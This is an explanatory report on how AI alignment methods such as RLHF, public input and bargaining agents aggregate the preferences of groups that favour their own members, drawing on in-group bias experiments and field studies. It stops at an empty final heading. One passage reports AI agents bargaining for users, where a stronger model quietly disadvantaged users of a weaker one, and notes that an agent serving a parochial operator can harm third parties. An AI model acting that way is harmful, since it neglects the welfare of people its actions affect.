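# How AI systems should combine the values of groups that care mainly about their own members

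## What is being added up, and why do limits on moral concern matter?

Preference aggregation combines many people's preferences into one choice or ranking. Elections do this with ballots. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly do it too, because a system with millions of users needs one set of default behaviours, and its users disagree about what those should be. A procedure for combining preferences is called an aggregation rule, and social choice theory is the study of such rules.

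People have preferences about other people as well as about themselves. Many care more about members of their own group than about outsiders, and some wish outsiders harm. Under a rule that counts all these preferences, how each person fares depends partly on who else cares about them. Suppose three people each give their own welfare a weight of 1. The first two also give each other's welfare a weight of 0.5, but they give the third person's welfare no weight, and the third cares only about themselves. Adding these preferences together gives the welfare of each of the first two a weight of 1.5 and the welfare of the third a weight of 1, even though nobody dislikes anyone. A person's total is their effective weight, which is how much their welfare counts in the combined result once everyone's concern for them is included.

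### In-groups, out-groups and the weight of concern

A person's in-group is the people they count as members of their own group, and the out-group is everyone else. Researchers define these groups in very different ways. *Do Crises Increase Parochial Behavior?* (2026) compares donations to local and non-local charities in England, using local authorities of about 170,000 people to define what is local. In *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) grouped German students by faculty in one study and football fans by club in another.

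The term parochial altruism comes from evolutionary theory. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The coevolution of parochial altruism and war*, used it for the combination of altruism, which is benefiting fellow group members while leaving oneself worse off, and parochialism, which they defined as hostility toward people outside the group. On a strict reading, a single act has to leave the person who does it worse off, help the in-group and hurt the out-group. *"Do the Right Thing" for Whom?* (2020), an experiment on group favouritism, separates this from the milder case of someone who gives money to both insiders and outsiders but gives the outsiders less. Ross and Pisor, in *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism*, note that some authors use the term more loosely to mean only in-group favouritism, which may not leave the favouring person worse off. Below, parochial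 altruism includes hostility toward outsiders, unlike in-group favouritism.

Böhm and colleagues give a formula that makes the differences exact. They write a person's utility, the number that ranks outcomes for that person, as

u = x + α·xᵢ + γ·xₒ

where x is the person's own payoff, xᵢ the payoff of a typical insider and xₒ that of a typical outsider. The multipliers α and γ are concern weights. If the two are equal, the person is a universalist, who cares about outsiders exactly as much as about insiders. If γ is smaller than α, the person favours the in-group, and what happens next depends on where γ lies relative to zero.

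If α is 0.5 and γ is 0.25, outsiders count for less than insiders, but a gain of 3 for an outsider still outweighs a loss of 1 for an insider. If γ is zero, which Böhm and colleagues label "outgroup neglect", no benefit to outsiders, however large, makes up for even the smallest loss to an insider, but the person would not give up anything to hurt outsiders either. If γ is negative ("outgroup hate"), the person would give something up to hurt them. At a γ of −0.25, giving up 1 is worthwhile if it takes more than 4 from an outsider. Ross and Pisor offered villagers in two Colombian communities the same ratio, letting them pay 1,000 pesos to cut another resident's payout by 4,000.

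Here, a parochial preference is any preference that gives outsiders' welfare less weight than insiders' welfare, no weight, or negative weight. Small positive weights add up, so outsiders' welfare can still decide the outcome if their stake is large enough. Zero weights add nothing, however many people hold them. Negative weights add up against the outsiders. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that it finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable, and he observed that a utilitarian, who adds up everyone's satisfaction, might well favour removing the minority. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, defends the example against the charge that it is fanciful by arguing that the hatred need not be extreme, because for any strength of prejudice, a large enough ratio of majority to minority will tip the sum.

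The formula simplifies in two ways. It uses a single γ for all outsiders, but Böhm and colleagues found that the same people can be more parochial toward one out-group than toward another. Selfishness can also look like impartiality, because someone with α and γ both at zero keeps all the money and so appears to treat insiders and outsiders alike. To address this, Böhm and colleagues had participants divide money between an insider and an outsider with nothing at stake for themselves.

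### Preferences about oneself and preferences about others

Philosophers faced the same problem when asking which preferences a fair government should count. Chang describes the answer of the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who distinguished personal preferences, about one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, about what other people get. In Dworkin's example of a law school that excludes black applicants, a white applicant may cast the same vote for exclusion either because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one.

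External preferences include mild favouritism and impartial benevolence as well as hatred. Chang describes a white man who is pleased when black people succeed but more pleased when other white people do, and Dworkin would count this preference as external. The economist John Harsanyi, writing earlier, used "personal preferences" more broadly than Dworkin, to include a person's greater concern for family and friends.

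Economists usually speak of self-regarding and other-regarding preferences. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori, 2026) models a person's utility as the sum of two parts, one for the person's own outcome and one for everybody else's. Its opening example is a wealthy voter who supports higher taxes on the wealthy out of concern for fairness. If taxes rise, the voter gets the policy they prefer but has less to spend. It is disputed whether society should count this person as better off, and some economists object that counting both the voter's concern for other people and the benefit to those people counts the benefit twice.

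The two kinds are not always easy to separate. Mori's sum requires that people do not care how their own outcome combines with other people's, and he concedes that school choice may break this condition, since a pupil may want a school because of who else will attend it. Concern weights are also limited, because they multiply another person's welfare, and people sometimes want things for others that those others do not want for themselves. Mori cites an experiment in which participants preferred to give strangers a health treatment rather than cash, a preference that no value of γ can describe.

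### Where AI systems combine preferences

Most large chatbots learn how to behave through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The developer uses many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a numerical score. The gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer the higher-scoring answer. In the usual version, they prefer it about 73 per cent of the time when the gap is 1 and about 88 per cent when it is 2. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

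This procedure does not explicitly involve groups or votes. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that it treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. If 70 of 100 raters prefer the first of two answers, the best-fitting gap between the answers' scores is about 0.85, whether the other 30 misread the question or belong to a group that the first answer insults. When the disagreement is real, fitting the score settles it, so the developer has in effect adopted a voting rule without choosing one.

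Developers also write down principles for their models and sometimes ask the public about them. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers against a written list of principles, and its judgements replace many human comparisons. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) observe in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that somebody must still decide who has a say in the list and how to combine their views. People have standing if they have a say, or at least if their welfare is taken into account. People without standing depend on the concern of those who have it.

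The largest AI companies have begun to experiment with collecting the public's views. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The two agreed about 80 per cent of the time, and OpenAI changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was investing in this kind of public feedback.

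Allocation algorithms raise the problem more directly, because giving something to one person means another goes without it. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) use people's stated preferences about who should receive a kidney and where a charity should send donated food, as well as preferences about chatbot answers. They infer a utility for each respondent from these choices and look for the decision policy that maximizes the weighted sum of utilities.

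Bargaining agents combine people's preferences without anyone adding them up. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), copies of the company's Claude model bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 employees. In the main run, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without human intervention. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some employees a stronger model and others a weaker one. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. How much each person's preferences counted therefore depended partly on the quality of their agent. Participants with the weaker model did not notice this disadvantage, and the deals of both models were rated equally fair.

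An AI agent that bargains for someone indifferent or hostile to outsiders can do its job perfectly and still do harm. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) calls a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effect on third parties, and socially aligned if its goals take into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Better engineering can improve direct alignment, but it cannot by itself produce social alignment when the operator's goals leave people out.

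### Welfare, elicited preference and considered judgement

Much of the case for adding preferences up rests on a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, that the AI system's preferences do so too, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then, given shared beliefs about the facts, the system's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

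U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem does not specify what the individual utilities measure. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that much confusion comes from failing to distinguish several candidates. Welfare preferences concern only a person's own welfare, not anyone else's. All-things-considered preferences, or considered judgement for short, are a person's view of what would be best overall, including social and moral considerations. Elicited preferences are whatever a particular method obtains from people, and they may match either of the other two or neither.

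Their example is a survey on whether users would personally enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes. Counting the answers equally seems to work if the aim is to add up immediate welfare. But it works poorly for finding out what people think is right, including legal and moral considerations, because the survey had no questions about the writers.

For groups that care mainly about their own members, the choice among these inputs matters a great deal. Welfare preferences exclude parochialism by definition, so a sum of them counts an outsider's welfare like anyone else's, provided that the outsider has standing and the weights are equal. Considered judgements include whatever concern or contempt people have for one another. They can be more generous than welfare preferences, as with the wealthy voter who wants higher taxes, or far worse. Elicited preferences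 may be of either kind, depending on how the question was worded, and whoever adds them up often cannot tell which. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) argues that RLHF has this problem, because a choice between two answers gives raters no way to separate what they like from what they think is good for the public, and both end up in one reward signal. OpenAI acknowledged a similar limit in its own exercise, which sought individual preferences on specific prompts and did not necessarily capture wider social effects.

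The kidney data show how easily a judgement about other people can be treated as the respondent's own welfare. Respondents say which of two patients should get the organ, and are neither patient themselves. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat the utility behind these answers as the welfare that respondents receive from the algorithm. This is a reasonable convention for proving theorems about aggregation rules, but a high total then means that respondents got the allocation they favoured, and does not directly measure how the patients fared.

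Raters often apply a standard rather than state a wish, as when a developer asks them which answer is less harmful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the result a goodness-of-a-kind judgement. Group boundaries can distort these judgements too, even when raters bear no ill will. If most raters do not recognise an antisemitic trope, most will mark the answer that contains it as harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that elicited preferences are best seen as information about what people care about, and that a good way of combining this information need not resemble the moral standard it serves.

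### The two-policy example

The sections below use one invented example to compare rules on the same numbers. A society of 100 people has three groups and must choose between policy X and policy Y.

| Group | Members | Welfare of each member under X | Welfare of each member under Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 30 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Total welfare | 100 | 340 | 400 |

The total is 340 for X (60 × 5 + 40 × 1) and 400 for Y (100 × 4). Each member of A gets one more unit under X than under Y, and everyone else gets three fewer, so A gains 60 units while B and C together lose 120. Under either policy, members of B get the same amount as members of C. B and C are separate groups so that the people in one can care, or not care, about the people in the other.

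The figures represent how well each person's own life goes, excluding any feelings about other people. The figures also rest on the assumption that a unit of welfare means the same for a member of A as for a member of C. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues caution that such comparisons always need a separate moral justification, which utility theory does not supply.

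## How much do people favour their own group in experiments?

Researchers infer concern weights from people's choices because they cannot observe the weights directly. They usually ask people to divide money or points between members of their own group and outsiders. The size of the bias depends heavily on the task.

### Groups with nothing behind them

The social psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to know whether discrimination needs a history of conflict. He concluded in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (Scientific American, 1970) that dividing people into groups is enough to cause it. In one experiment, described in Age of the Sage's *Intergroup Discrimination Experiments*, the experimenters put 64 Bristol schoolboys aged 14 and 15 into groups of eight, supposedly by how well they estimated numbers of dots. Neeson's *Two Key Studies of Prejudice & Discrimination* summarises a later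 experiment with 48 boys, which used slides of paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The boys believed that their taste in art had decided their group, but the assignment was random.

Participants in these experiments distribute points between other people, not themselves, and know the recipients only by a code number and a group label. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) lists three strategies that people tend to follow: getting the most points for both groups combined, getting the most for the in-group, and making the gap between the groups as wide as possible.

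Suppose the options run from 7 points for an insider and 1 for an outsider, through 13 each, to 19 for the insider and 25 for the outsider. The last option is best for both. Someone who picks the first gives up 12 of the insider's points to keep 24 from the outsider. That choice fits the formula only if γ, the weight on outsiders, is negative and more than half the size of α, the weight on insiders. A choice of 13 each fits only if γ happens to be exactly minus half of α, so it probably reflects a preference for equality, which the formula leaves out.

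*Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) points out that Tajfel's experiments remove the considerations people normally use when they share things out, such as merit, need and past dealings, and that participants may do what they think the experimenter expects. This makes the experiments weaker evidence of how much people discriminate in ordinary life, but they still show that a nearly meaningless label can influence people who have no other basis for choosing.

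### The average bias in cooperation

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) pooled the results of 212 experiments. People cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders, by an average of 0.32 standard deviations (d = 0.32). If cooperation follows a bell curve, a random person dealing with an insider will be more cooperative than a random person dealing with an outsider about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no bias.

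The size of the bias differed a lot between types of game. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. In games like this, where the players do not depend on each other, d was only 0.19. In social dilemmas, where each player's earnings depend on what the others do, it was 0.42. The bias was also stronger when both players knew each other's group than when only one did.

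*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest cross-national experiment, with 18,411 participants. Each participant made 12 decisions, every time with a different partner. In each decision, they had 10 units of money and chose how many to give to their partner, knowing that the partner would receive double that amount and faced the same choice. Four partners came from the participant's own nation, four came from other nations, and four had no stated nationality.

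On average, participants gave away 41 per cent of their units. They gave more to compatriots in all 42 nations, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The overall effect size (d) was 0.22, ranging from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela. The bias varied much more between individuals than between nations, with a standard deviation of 1.25 within nations and 0.13 between them. Most participants made hypothetical choices, but paying people in Brazil, India and Poland made no detectable difference.

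Some more recent studies have found much larger effects, and others have found none. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (2025) found favouritism in every country, with an overall odds ratio of 4.57. At that ratio, someone who makes the generous choice half the time with an outsider would make it 82 per cent of the time with an insider. Participants who were generous overall discriminated more than selfish ones did, though the pattern reversed in some countries.

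By contrast, *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups* (2025) found no average bias among participants in a mentoring programme, who played a similar game with people from their own centre and from another. Sixty-eight per cent treated both alike, 16 per cent favoured their own centre and 16 per cent favoured the other. Bias also depends on group norms. In *Egalitarian norms can deflate identity-bias link in real-life groups* (2025), the average bias score was 6.77 when participants' own group had a norm of favouritism and 2.51 when it had a norm of equality.

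### Dividing money between other people

In cooperation games, people's choices reflect self-interest as well as concern for others. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, avoided this as Böhm and colleagues did, by having people divide money between two others. Their survey, part of the Gallup World Poll, covered nearly 64,000 people in nationally representative samples from 60 countries. Respondents divided a hypothetical $1,000, adjusted for national income, between two people with the same standard of living. In two questions, one recipient was a stranger from the respondent's country and the other was someone closer, such as a relative, a neighbour or a person of the same religion. In a third, one recipient was a compatriot and the other was someone from anywhere in the world.

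The more distant person received 37 per cent of the money on average. About 27 per cent of respondents divided the money equally, and 6 per cent always gave everything to the closer person. Favouritism was strongest toward family and weaker toward people who shared only the respondent's religion or ethnicity. The distant person's average share ranged from about 26 per cent in China, India and Israel to 46 per cent in Ethiopia, but differences between countries explained only 8.4 per cent of the variation between individuals.

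Some countries rank differently depending on the method. India is among the least universalist countries in this survey, but its bias in the cooperation game of Romano and colleagues is slightly below average (d = 0.20). China shows strong favouritism in both the survey and the game, and Nigeria shows little in either.

Cappelen and colleagues also tested whether people think their own favouritism is morally wrong. They asked a random half of respondents to do what they thought was morally right. This lowered the average share for the closer person by only 0.6 percentage points, from 63.4 per cent. Many people evidently believe that they should favour those close to them, so asking for moral judgements instead of wishes would not remove this favouritism from the input to an aggregation rule. The researchers also told some of the respondents who answered the moral question to assume that the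 two recipients were equally good people. This made no significant difference, which suggests that respondents do not favour insiders mainly because they think them more deserving.

Before calculating these averages, the researchers reversed 5.6 per cent of all the choices. Respondents had given less to the closer person in 11 per cent of the choices, and in many of these cases it appeared that the respondent had misunderstood the question or the interviewer had recorded the answer the wrong way round. The evidence was that respondents who seemed most generous to strangers were less likely to report having helped one. The reversal could have raised the average share for the closer person by at most about 5.6 percentage points, so it does not account for the favouritism.

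### Helping insiders without harming outsiders

When people divide a fixed sum between an insider and an outsider, giving more to one leaves less for the other, so their choice doesn't show whether they want to help the insider or harm the outsider. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate"*, designed the Intergroup Prisoner's Dilemma–Maximizing Difference game to separate these motives. It has two groups of three players. Each player can keep their money, put it in a pool that helps their own group, or put it in a pool that helps their own group equally but also harms the other group.

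Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues (2023), in *Parochial reciprocity*, used the following payoffs for each unit of money:

| Use of one unit | The player | Each of the two other insiders | Each of the three outsiders | All six together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Help own group | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Help own group and harm the other | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Keeping the money is best for the individual player, whatever the others do. Helping the in-group without harming anyone produces the highest total. The two pools benefit insiders equally, so under the concern-weight formula a player choosing between them will pick the harmless pool if γ is positive and the harmful one if γ is negative, and will have no reason to prefer either if γ is zero. Because harming the other group costs nothing extra, the game can detect very slight hostility but cannot measure its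 strength.

In the original experiment, most players helped their own group and chose not to harm the other. Columbus and colleagues note that the same pattern appears between groups that are strongly hostile to each other, citing Weisel and Böhm's study of football fans and supporters of political parties, *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*. De Dreu, Fariña and colleagues (2022), in *Prosociality as a foundation for intergroup conflict*, count more than 20 experiments with this game in the United States, Europe and the Middle East. Players consistently put money in the harmful pool, but less than in the harmless one, and the amount varied more between experiments.

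Columbus and colleagues ran the game with 973 supporters of the US Democratic Party, with Republicans as the out-group. On average, the Democrats kept 44 per cent of their money, put 36 per cent in the harmless pool and put 19 per cent in the harmful one. So about a third of what they gave up for their group also hurt Republicans, although the harmless pool would have helped fellow Democrats just as much.

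### Harm that costs both sides

Cacault, Goette and colleagues (2015), in *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?*, suspected that this game understates aggression, because players who can be attacked may hold back for fear of retaliation. They ran an experiment in Lausanne, mostly with undergraduates, in which some groups could attack others that had no means of responding. The 48 potential attackers played six rounds in groups of three, with 30 units each per round. They could keep their units or put them in three projects:

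- Project A doubled each unit and shared the result among the three insiders, with the experimenter paying for the increase.
- Project B gave insiders the same return, but took the extra unit from the victim group.
- Project C gave insiders nothing and took one unit from the victims, so that both sides lost.

The researchers define "strong aggression" as harming outsiders without any gain for one's own group over a peaceful alternative, and without any strategic reason such as retaliation. Contributing to project B or C fits this definition. In a typical round, players put about 9 units in project A, 5 in B and 1 in C. Of the 33 players who used B, 12 said they wanted to harm the other group while benefiting their own, and another 5 mentioned only the harm. Of the 18 who used C, 11 said they wanted to harm the other group.

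Project C is hard to explain even as hostility to outsiders. Project B takes just as much from the victims but gives something to the player and the rest of the in-group, so no pair of concern weights can explain choosing C over B unless the player also wants to hurt insiders. Most of those who chose C did so at least twice, which makes a simple mistake less likely, but a few said they were just testing it.

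The contributions to B are stronger evidence that some people have a negative γ. But not all of them reflect hostility, since six players called B the safest or most profitable project and three saw no difference between A and B. The experiment was also small, and other results are evidence against a negative γ. Columbus and colleagues cite an earlier study in which aggression fell drastically once the out-group could no longer do harm.

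### Caring less or expecting less?

Someone may cooperate less with outsiders because they care less about them, or because they expect less cooperation in return. Everett and colleagues call these explanations preferences and beliefs, and link each to a theory. Social identity theory holds that people make their group part of how they see themselves, so they favour it partly to feel good about themselves. The theory of bounded generalized reciprocity holds that people treat their group as a network in which others will return favours, whether or not they care more about its members.

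The meta-analysis by Balliet and colleagues found that favouritism is weaker where nobody can return a favour, which supports the second theory. De Dreu and colleagues describe an experiment that led children and adults in the United States and Germany to expect to work with the other group instead of their own. This reduced the bias in minimal groups like Tajfel's. Dunham (2018) argues instead, in *Mere Membership*, that many and perhaps most forms of in-group bias arise spontaneously, from an early age, when people see themselves as members of a group. The money splits of Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that expectations do not fully explain the bias, since the two strangers, one from the respondent's country and one from anywhere in the world, are equally unlikely to repay the respondent.

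In the 42-nation experiment, participants expected more cooperation from compatriots, and these expectations were correlated with favouritism. But they accounted for only part of it (a coefficient of 0.06, compared with 0.29 for the whole effect). Favouritism was no stronger when participants knew their choices would be published under a pseudonym, which counts against the idea that people favour compatriots mainly to build a good reputation.

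Columbus and colleagues tested the two explanations. On the first day, they measured how much of their own payoff Democrats would give up for a fellow Democrat and for a Republican. On the second day, participants predicted what members of each party would do in the game. They then made their own choices for two cases, one in which the Republicans' attacks would take effect and one in which they would not. Participants spent 22.5 of their 100 units on harm when the threat was real and 16.6, about a quarter less, when it was not.

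Under threat, Democrats who expected more harm from Republicans also inflicted more harm on them, but without a threat this relationship was not statistically significant. The researchers call this pattern parochial reciprocity, meaning retaliation for actual or expected harm to the in-group. Concern for fellow Democrats did not predict harm to Republicans, and people who cared more about one group also tended to care more about the other, with a correlation of 0.52. This contradicts the assumption that loyalty to one's own group goes together with hostility to others.

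In a further comparison, beliefs explained 19 per cent of the variation in harm and preferences only 5 per cent, and the two together left most of it unexplained. The 19 per cent figure overstates how much expectations about outsiders matter, because the strongest predictor by far was how much harm people expected from their fellow Democrats. Participants may have been conforming to what they thought others would do, or assuming that others would act as they did. The researchers also measured beliefs on the same day as the choices and in the same terms, but measured preferences a day earlier with a different task, which probably made beliefs look more important by comparison.

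Other experiments also suggest that people respond to how outsiders treat them. *Social motives in intergroup conflict* (Weisel and Zultan, 2016) found that people's behaviour in a conflict depended on whether the out-group's actions harmed them, but not on how their own actions affected the out-group. In *Humans reciprocate by discriminating against group peers* (Hugh-Jones, Ron and Zultan), people sent money to a partner who could return some of it. Those who got more back were later more generous to other members of the partner's group, though this effect was about half as large as the effect on generosity to the partner.

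### Why the difference matters for aggregation

The two-policy example shows why this dispute matters. Suppose a member of group A has an α of 0.8 and a γ of 0.7. Under the formula u = x + α·xᵢ + γ·xₒ, policy X scores 9.7 (5 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.7 × 1) and policy Y scores 10 (4 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.7 × 4), so they prefer Y. Now suppose they wrongly believe that outsiders who gain under Y will use their new resources to attack group A, costing each member one unit of welfare. The score for Y falls to 8.2, and they vote for X. Correcting this belief before counting the votes would restore their vote for Y without overriding anything they care about.

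A second member of A has the same α, a γ of only 0.2 and no false beliefs. For them, X scores 9.2 and Y scores 8. They already know the outsiders' intentions, so information about those intentions cannot change their preference for X. An aggregation procedure has to count that preference as it is, limit its influence or try to change it.

Even when people's choices depend on their beliefs about outsiders, correcting those beliefs has limits, because low expectations can be accurate. People in most countries do give less to foreigners than to compatriots, so someone who expects this of foreigners has no false belief to correct. A credible guarantee against being exploited may then help more than information, as when Columbus and colleagues removed that threat from their game.

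### What weights can the data supply?

Turning these results into concern weights requires assumptions that the experiments do not test. Under the simple linear formula, anyone who cares even slightly more about an insider would give that person all the money, but most people in the survey by Cappelen and colleagues did not. The researchers therefore assume that each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more. If the value of money grows with the logarithm of the amount, the insider's share is α/(α + γ). The distant person received 37 per cent on average, which would then imply a weight 0.59 times the closer person's (37/63).

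The same split implies very different weights under different assumptions about how quickly extra money loses value. The table shows the outsider's weight as a fraction of the insider's if the value of money is the square root of the amount, its logarithm, or minus one divided by the amount. Extra money loses value most slowly with the square root and fastest with the last.

| Share given to the distant person | Slower fall | Logarithm | Faster fall |
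|---|---|---|---|
| 26% (the lowest country averages) | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 37% (average of all respondents) | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| 46% (Ethiopia) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

These figures are only ratios. A ratio of 0.59 could mean weights of 1 and 0.59 or of 0.1 and 0.059, and the difference matters whenever people's own interests are also at stake. Columbus and colleagues' first-day task does compare other people's payoffs with the participant's own. The resulting angles averaged 0.47 for fellow Democrats and 0.31 for Republicans. If these are radians, they correspond to weights of roughly 0.5 and 0.3 relative to the participant's own payoff. The average weight was positive even for political opponents, though a minority may have negative weights, as both the harmful pool and Cacault and colleagues' project B suggest.

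The weights also aren't fixed traits that an AI system could measure once and reuse. Choices changed when an attack could no longer take effect, and bias was much lower under an egalitarian norm. The weights are also only modestly linked to behaviour outside the experiments. In the survey, people who split the money equally were only 6 percentage points more likely to have recently helped a stranger than those who gave a stranger nothing. To learn how an aggregation rule would treat outsiders, a designer should therefore test it with a wide range of weights, including zero for some people and negative values for a few.

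## What do field studies of small communities add?

In most of the experiments described so far, participants dealt with strangers, and some of the groups had existed for only a few minutes. Researchers have also run games in villages, where the groups are clans or ethnic communities whose members keep living near each other after the researchers leave. Anthropologists have recorded how some of these communities treated outsiders over several generations, which is longer than any experiment can run.

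### Boundaries that move

The Iban of north-western Borneo changed their treatment of outsiders dramatically within two centuries. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* (Hruschka and Henrich, 2013) reports that when colonisers first met them, the Iban farmed rice, hunted, and shared long-houses of 100 to 200 people. They also took human heads, believing this could cure a group member or rescue a member's soul. Killing a group member was a transgression comparable to incest, and the Iban defined a tribe partly as the people who did not take one another's heads.

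Headhunting of this kind does not require hatred, because someone who gives outsiders' welfare no weight (a γ of zero) would take a head whenever the benefit to insiders seemed worth the risk.

Colonial and later state governments banned the practice by force. Many Iban now work for wages alongside members of groups their ancestors fought, and many think of themselves as Malaysian citizens as well as Iban. Violence has occasionally recurred. Because the change began with force, it is hard to tell how much people's concern for outsiders grew and how much the law just stopped them from killing.

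Boundaries can also move much faster. Among the Nuer of Sudan, whom the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied, changes in competition over resources can change who counts as an insider. Among Enga farmers in Papua New Guinea, rituals that dehumanise another group can quickly turn allies into enemies. A survey of how much people care about a neighbouring clan would be out of date once the clan became an ally, even if people's concern for allies and for enemies had not changed.

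### Who protects whom in Papua New Guinea

The economists Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr ran an experiment with two groups in Papua New Guinea, the Wolimbka and the Ngenika, who were not hostile to each other. The blog article *Beware of the Others?* (2006) describes the design and results. One player, the dictator, received 10 kina, a good day's wage, and chose how much to give to a recipient. A third player had 5 kina and could spend up to 2 of them to punish the dictator, who lost 3 kina for each kina spent. The third player chose a punishment for every possible transfer before learning the actual one.

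The researchers varied which of the three players belonged to the same group. In every combination, third players punished more when the dictator gave less, but the strength of the punishment differed:

| | Recipient from the punisher's group | Recipient from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator from the punisher's group | Strong | Much weaker |
| Dictator from the other group | Strongest | Much weaker |

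Punishment depended more on the recipient's group than on the dictator's. Punishers were harsher on selfish dictators when the recipient came from the punisher's own group. When the recipient was an insider, they were also more lenient toward a dictator from their own group, but this difference was smaller. Dictators expected this pattern of punishment, and they generally gave more to recipients from their own group.

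The concern-weight formula cannot explain these choices. The recipient gets the same amount whether or not the third player punishes, so concern for the recipient's payoff gives no reason to punish. Paying 1 kina to take 3 from a fellow insider would require an α below minus one third. The punishers seem to have been enforcing a rule about sharing, and they enforced it more strictly when the victim was from their own group. Similarly, a rater who marks down unfair or insulting AI answers may have nothing against outsiders and still be slower to object on their behalf.

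Fehr told the podcast Science Update that the tendency probably exists in modern societies too. Its strength may well differ between them, since willingness to punish does. In the experiments reported in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, all 15 populations showed some willingness to pay to punish unequal sharing, but to very different degrees.

### Are distant wrongs less bad?

People may also judge a wrong to be less serious when it happens far away. In a 2015 study, the anthropologist Daniel Fessler and colleagues tested this in seven societies: the Tsimane of Bolivia, the Shuar of Ecuador, the Karo Batak of Indonesia, the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea, and residents of Yasawa in Fiji, Storozhnitsa in Ukraine, and California. Participants rated seven harmful acts, such as a man beating his wife without provocation, on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good".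 They then rated each act again, supposing that a local authority had approved of it, that it had happened long ago, or that it had happened far away.

The researchers hypothesize that people condemn wrongs largely because doing so benefits them in their own community, an idea they call moral parochialism. If so, people should condemn a wrong less when it is more distant or when a local authority approves of it. The researchers found this pattern in all seven societies.

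In *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial* (2016), Piazza and Sousa counted the same answers differently. When people had first called an act bad, they still called it bad after the story changed in 77 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the society and the change. Even if a move from "extremely bad" to "bad" counts as softening, 56 to 83 per cent of answers did not soften. They argued that a minority response cannot support a theory about how human moral judgement evolved.

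In *Moral parochialism misunderstood* (2016), Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues replied that their hypothesis predicts weaker condemnation of distant wrongs, not acceptance of them. More than 4 times as many participants softened their judgement as hardened it when an authority approved of the act, more than 9 times as many when the act was long ago, and more than 11 times as many when it was far away. When the researchers reduced the scale to "wrong" and "not wrong", as their critics preferred, the evidence still supported the hypothesis in six of the seven societies.

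Some of this imbalance comes from the scale, because anyone who started at "extremely bad" could only soften. Piazza and Sousa's figures also imply a smaller imbalance, roughly three to one. Still, by either count, most people condemned distant wrongs as firmly as local ones, and those who changed their answer usually softened it. An average of the ratings would reflect this minority's answers, but a majority vote on whether an act is wrong would not. But the study is only indirect evidence about outsiders, because it varied where the act happened and did not directly vary the victim's group.

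### Seeking out outsiders in lowland Bolivia

In some places, people look for partners outside their group. In *The Perfect Stranger*, Pisor (2016) studied three farming populations in lowland Bolivia (the Tsimane', the Mosetén and the Interculturales), partly with Michael Gurven. In a game, participants were very generous to strangers from both their own group and other groups.

Pisor's explanation is that outsiders are useful. When a bad harvest hits a whole community at once, nobody inside it can help, but a friend elsewhere may still have food. Outsiders can also provide access to market goods. As this explanation predicts, participants who saw themselves as worse off than others in their community invested more in outsiders. Participants also gave more to strangers from groups they thought had better access to markets or political resources.

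Other measures of access gave different results. In one population, people who owned more market goods valued outsiders less. This could mean they needed outsiders less, but Pisor suggests they may have faced discrimination when they went to market.

Generosity of this kind would look like a positive γ in a game, but people may be generous partly because they expect to benefit later. They might stop giving for that reason if they found a better form of insurance.

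### Need and identity in two Colombian communities

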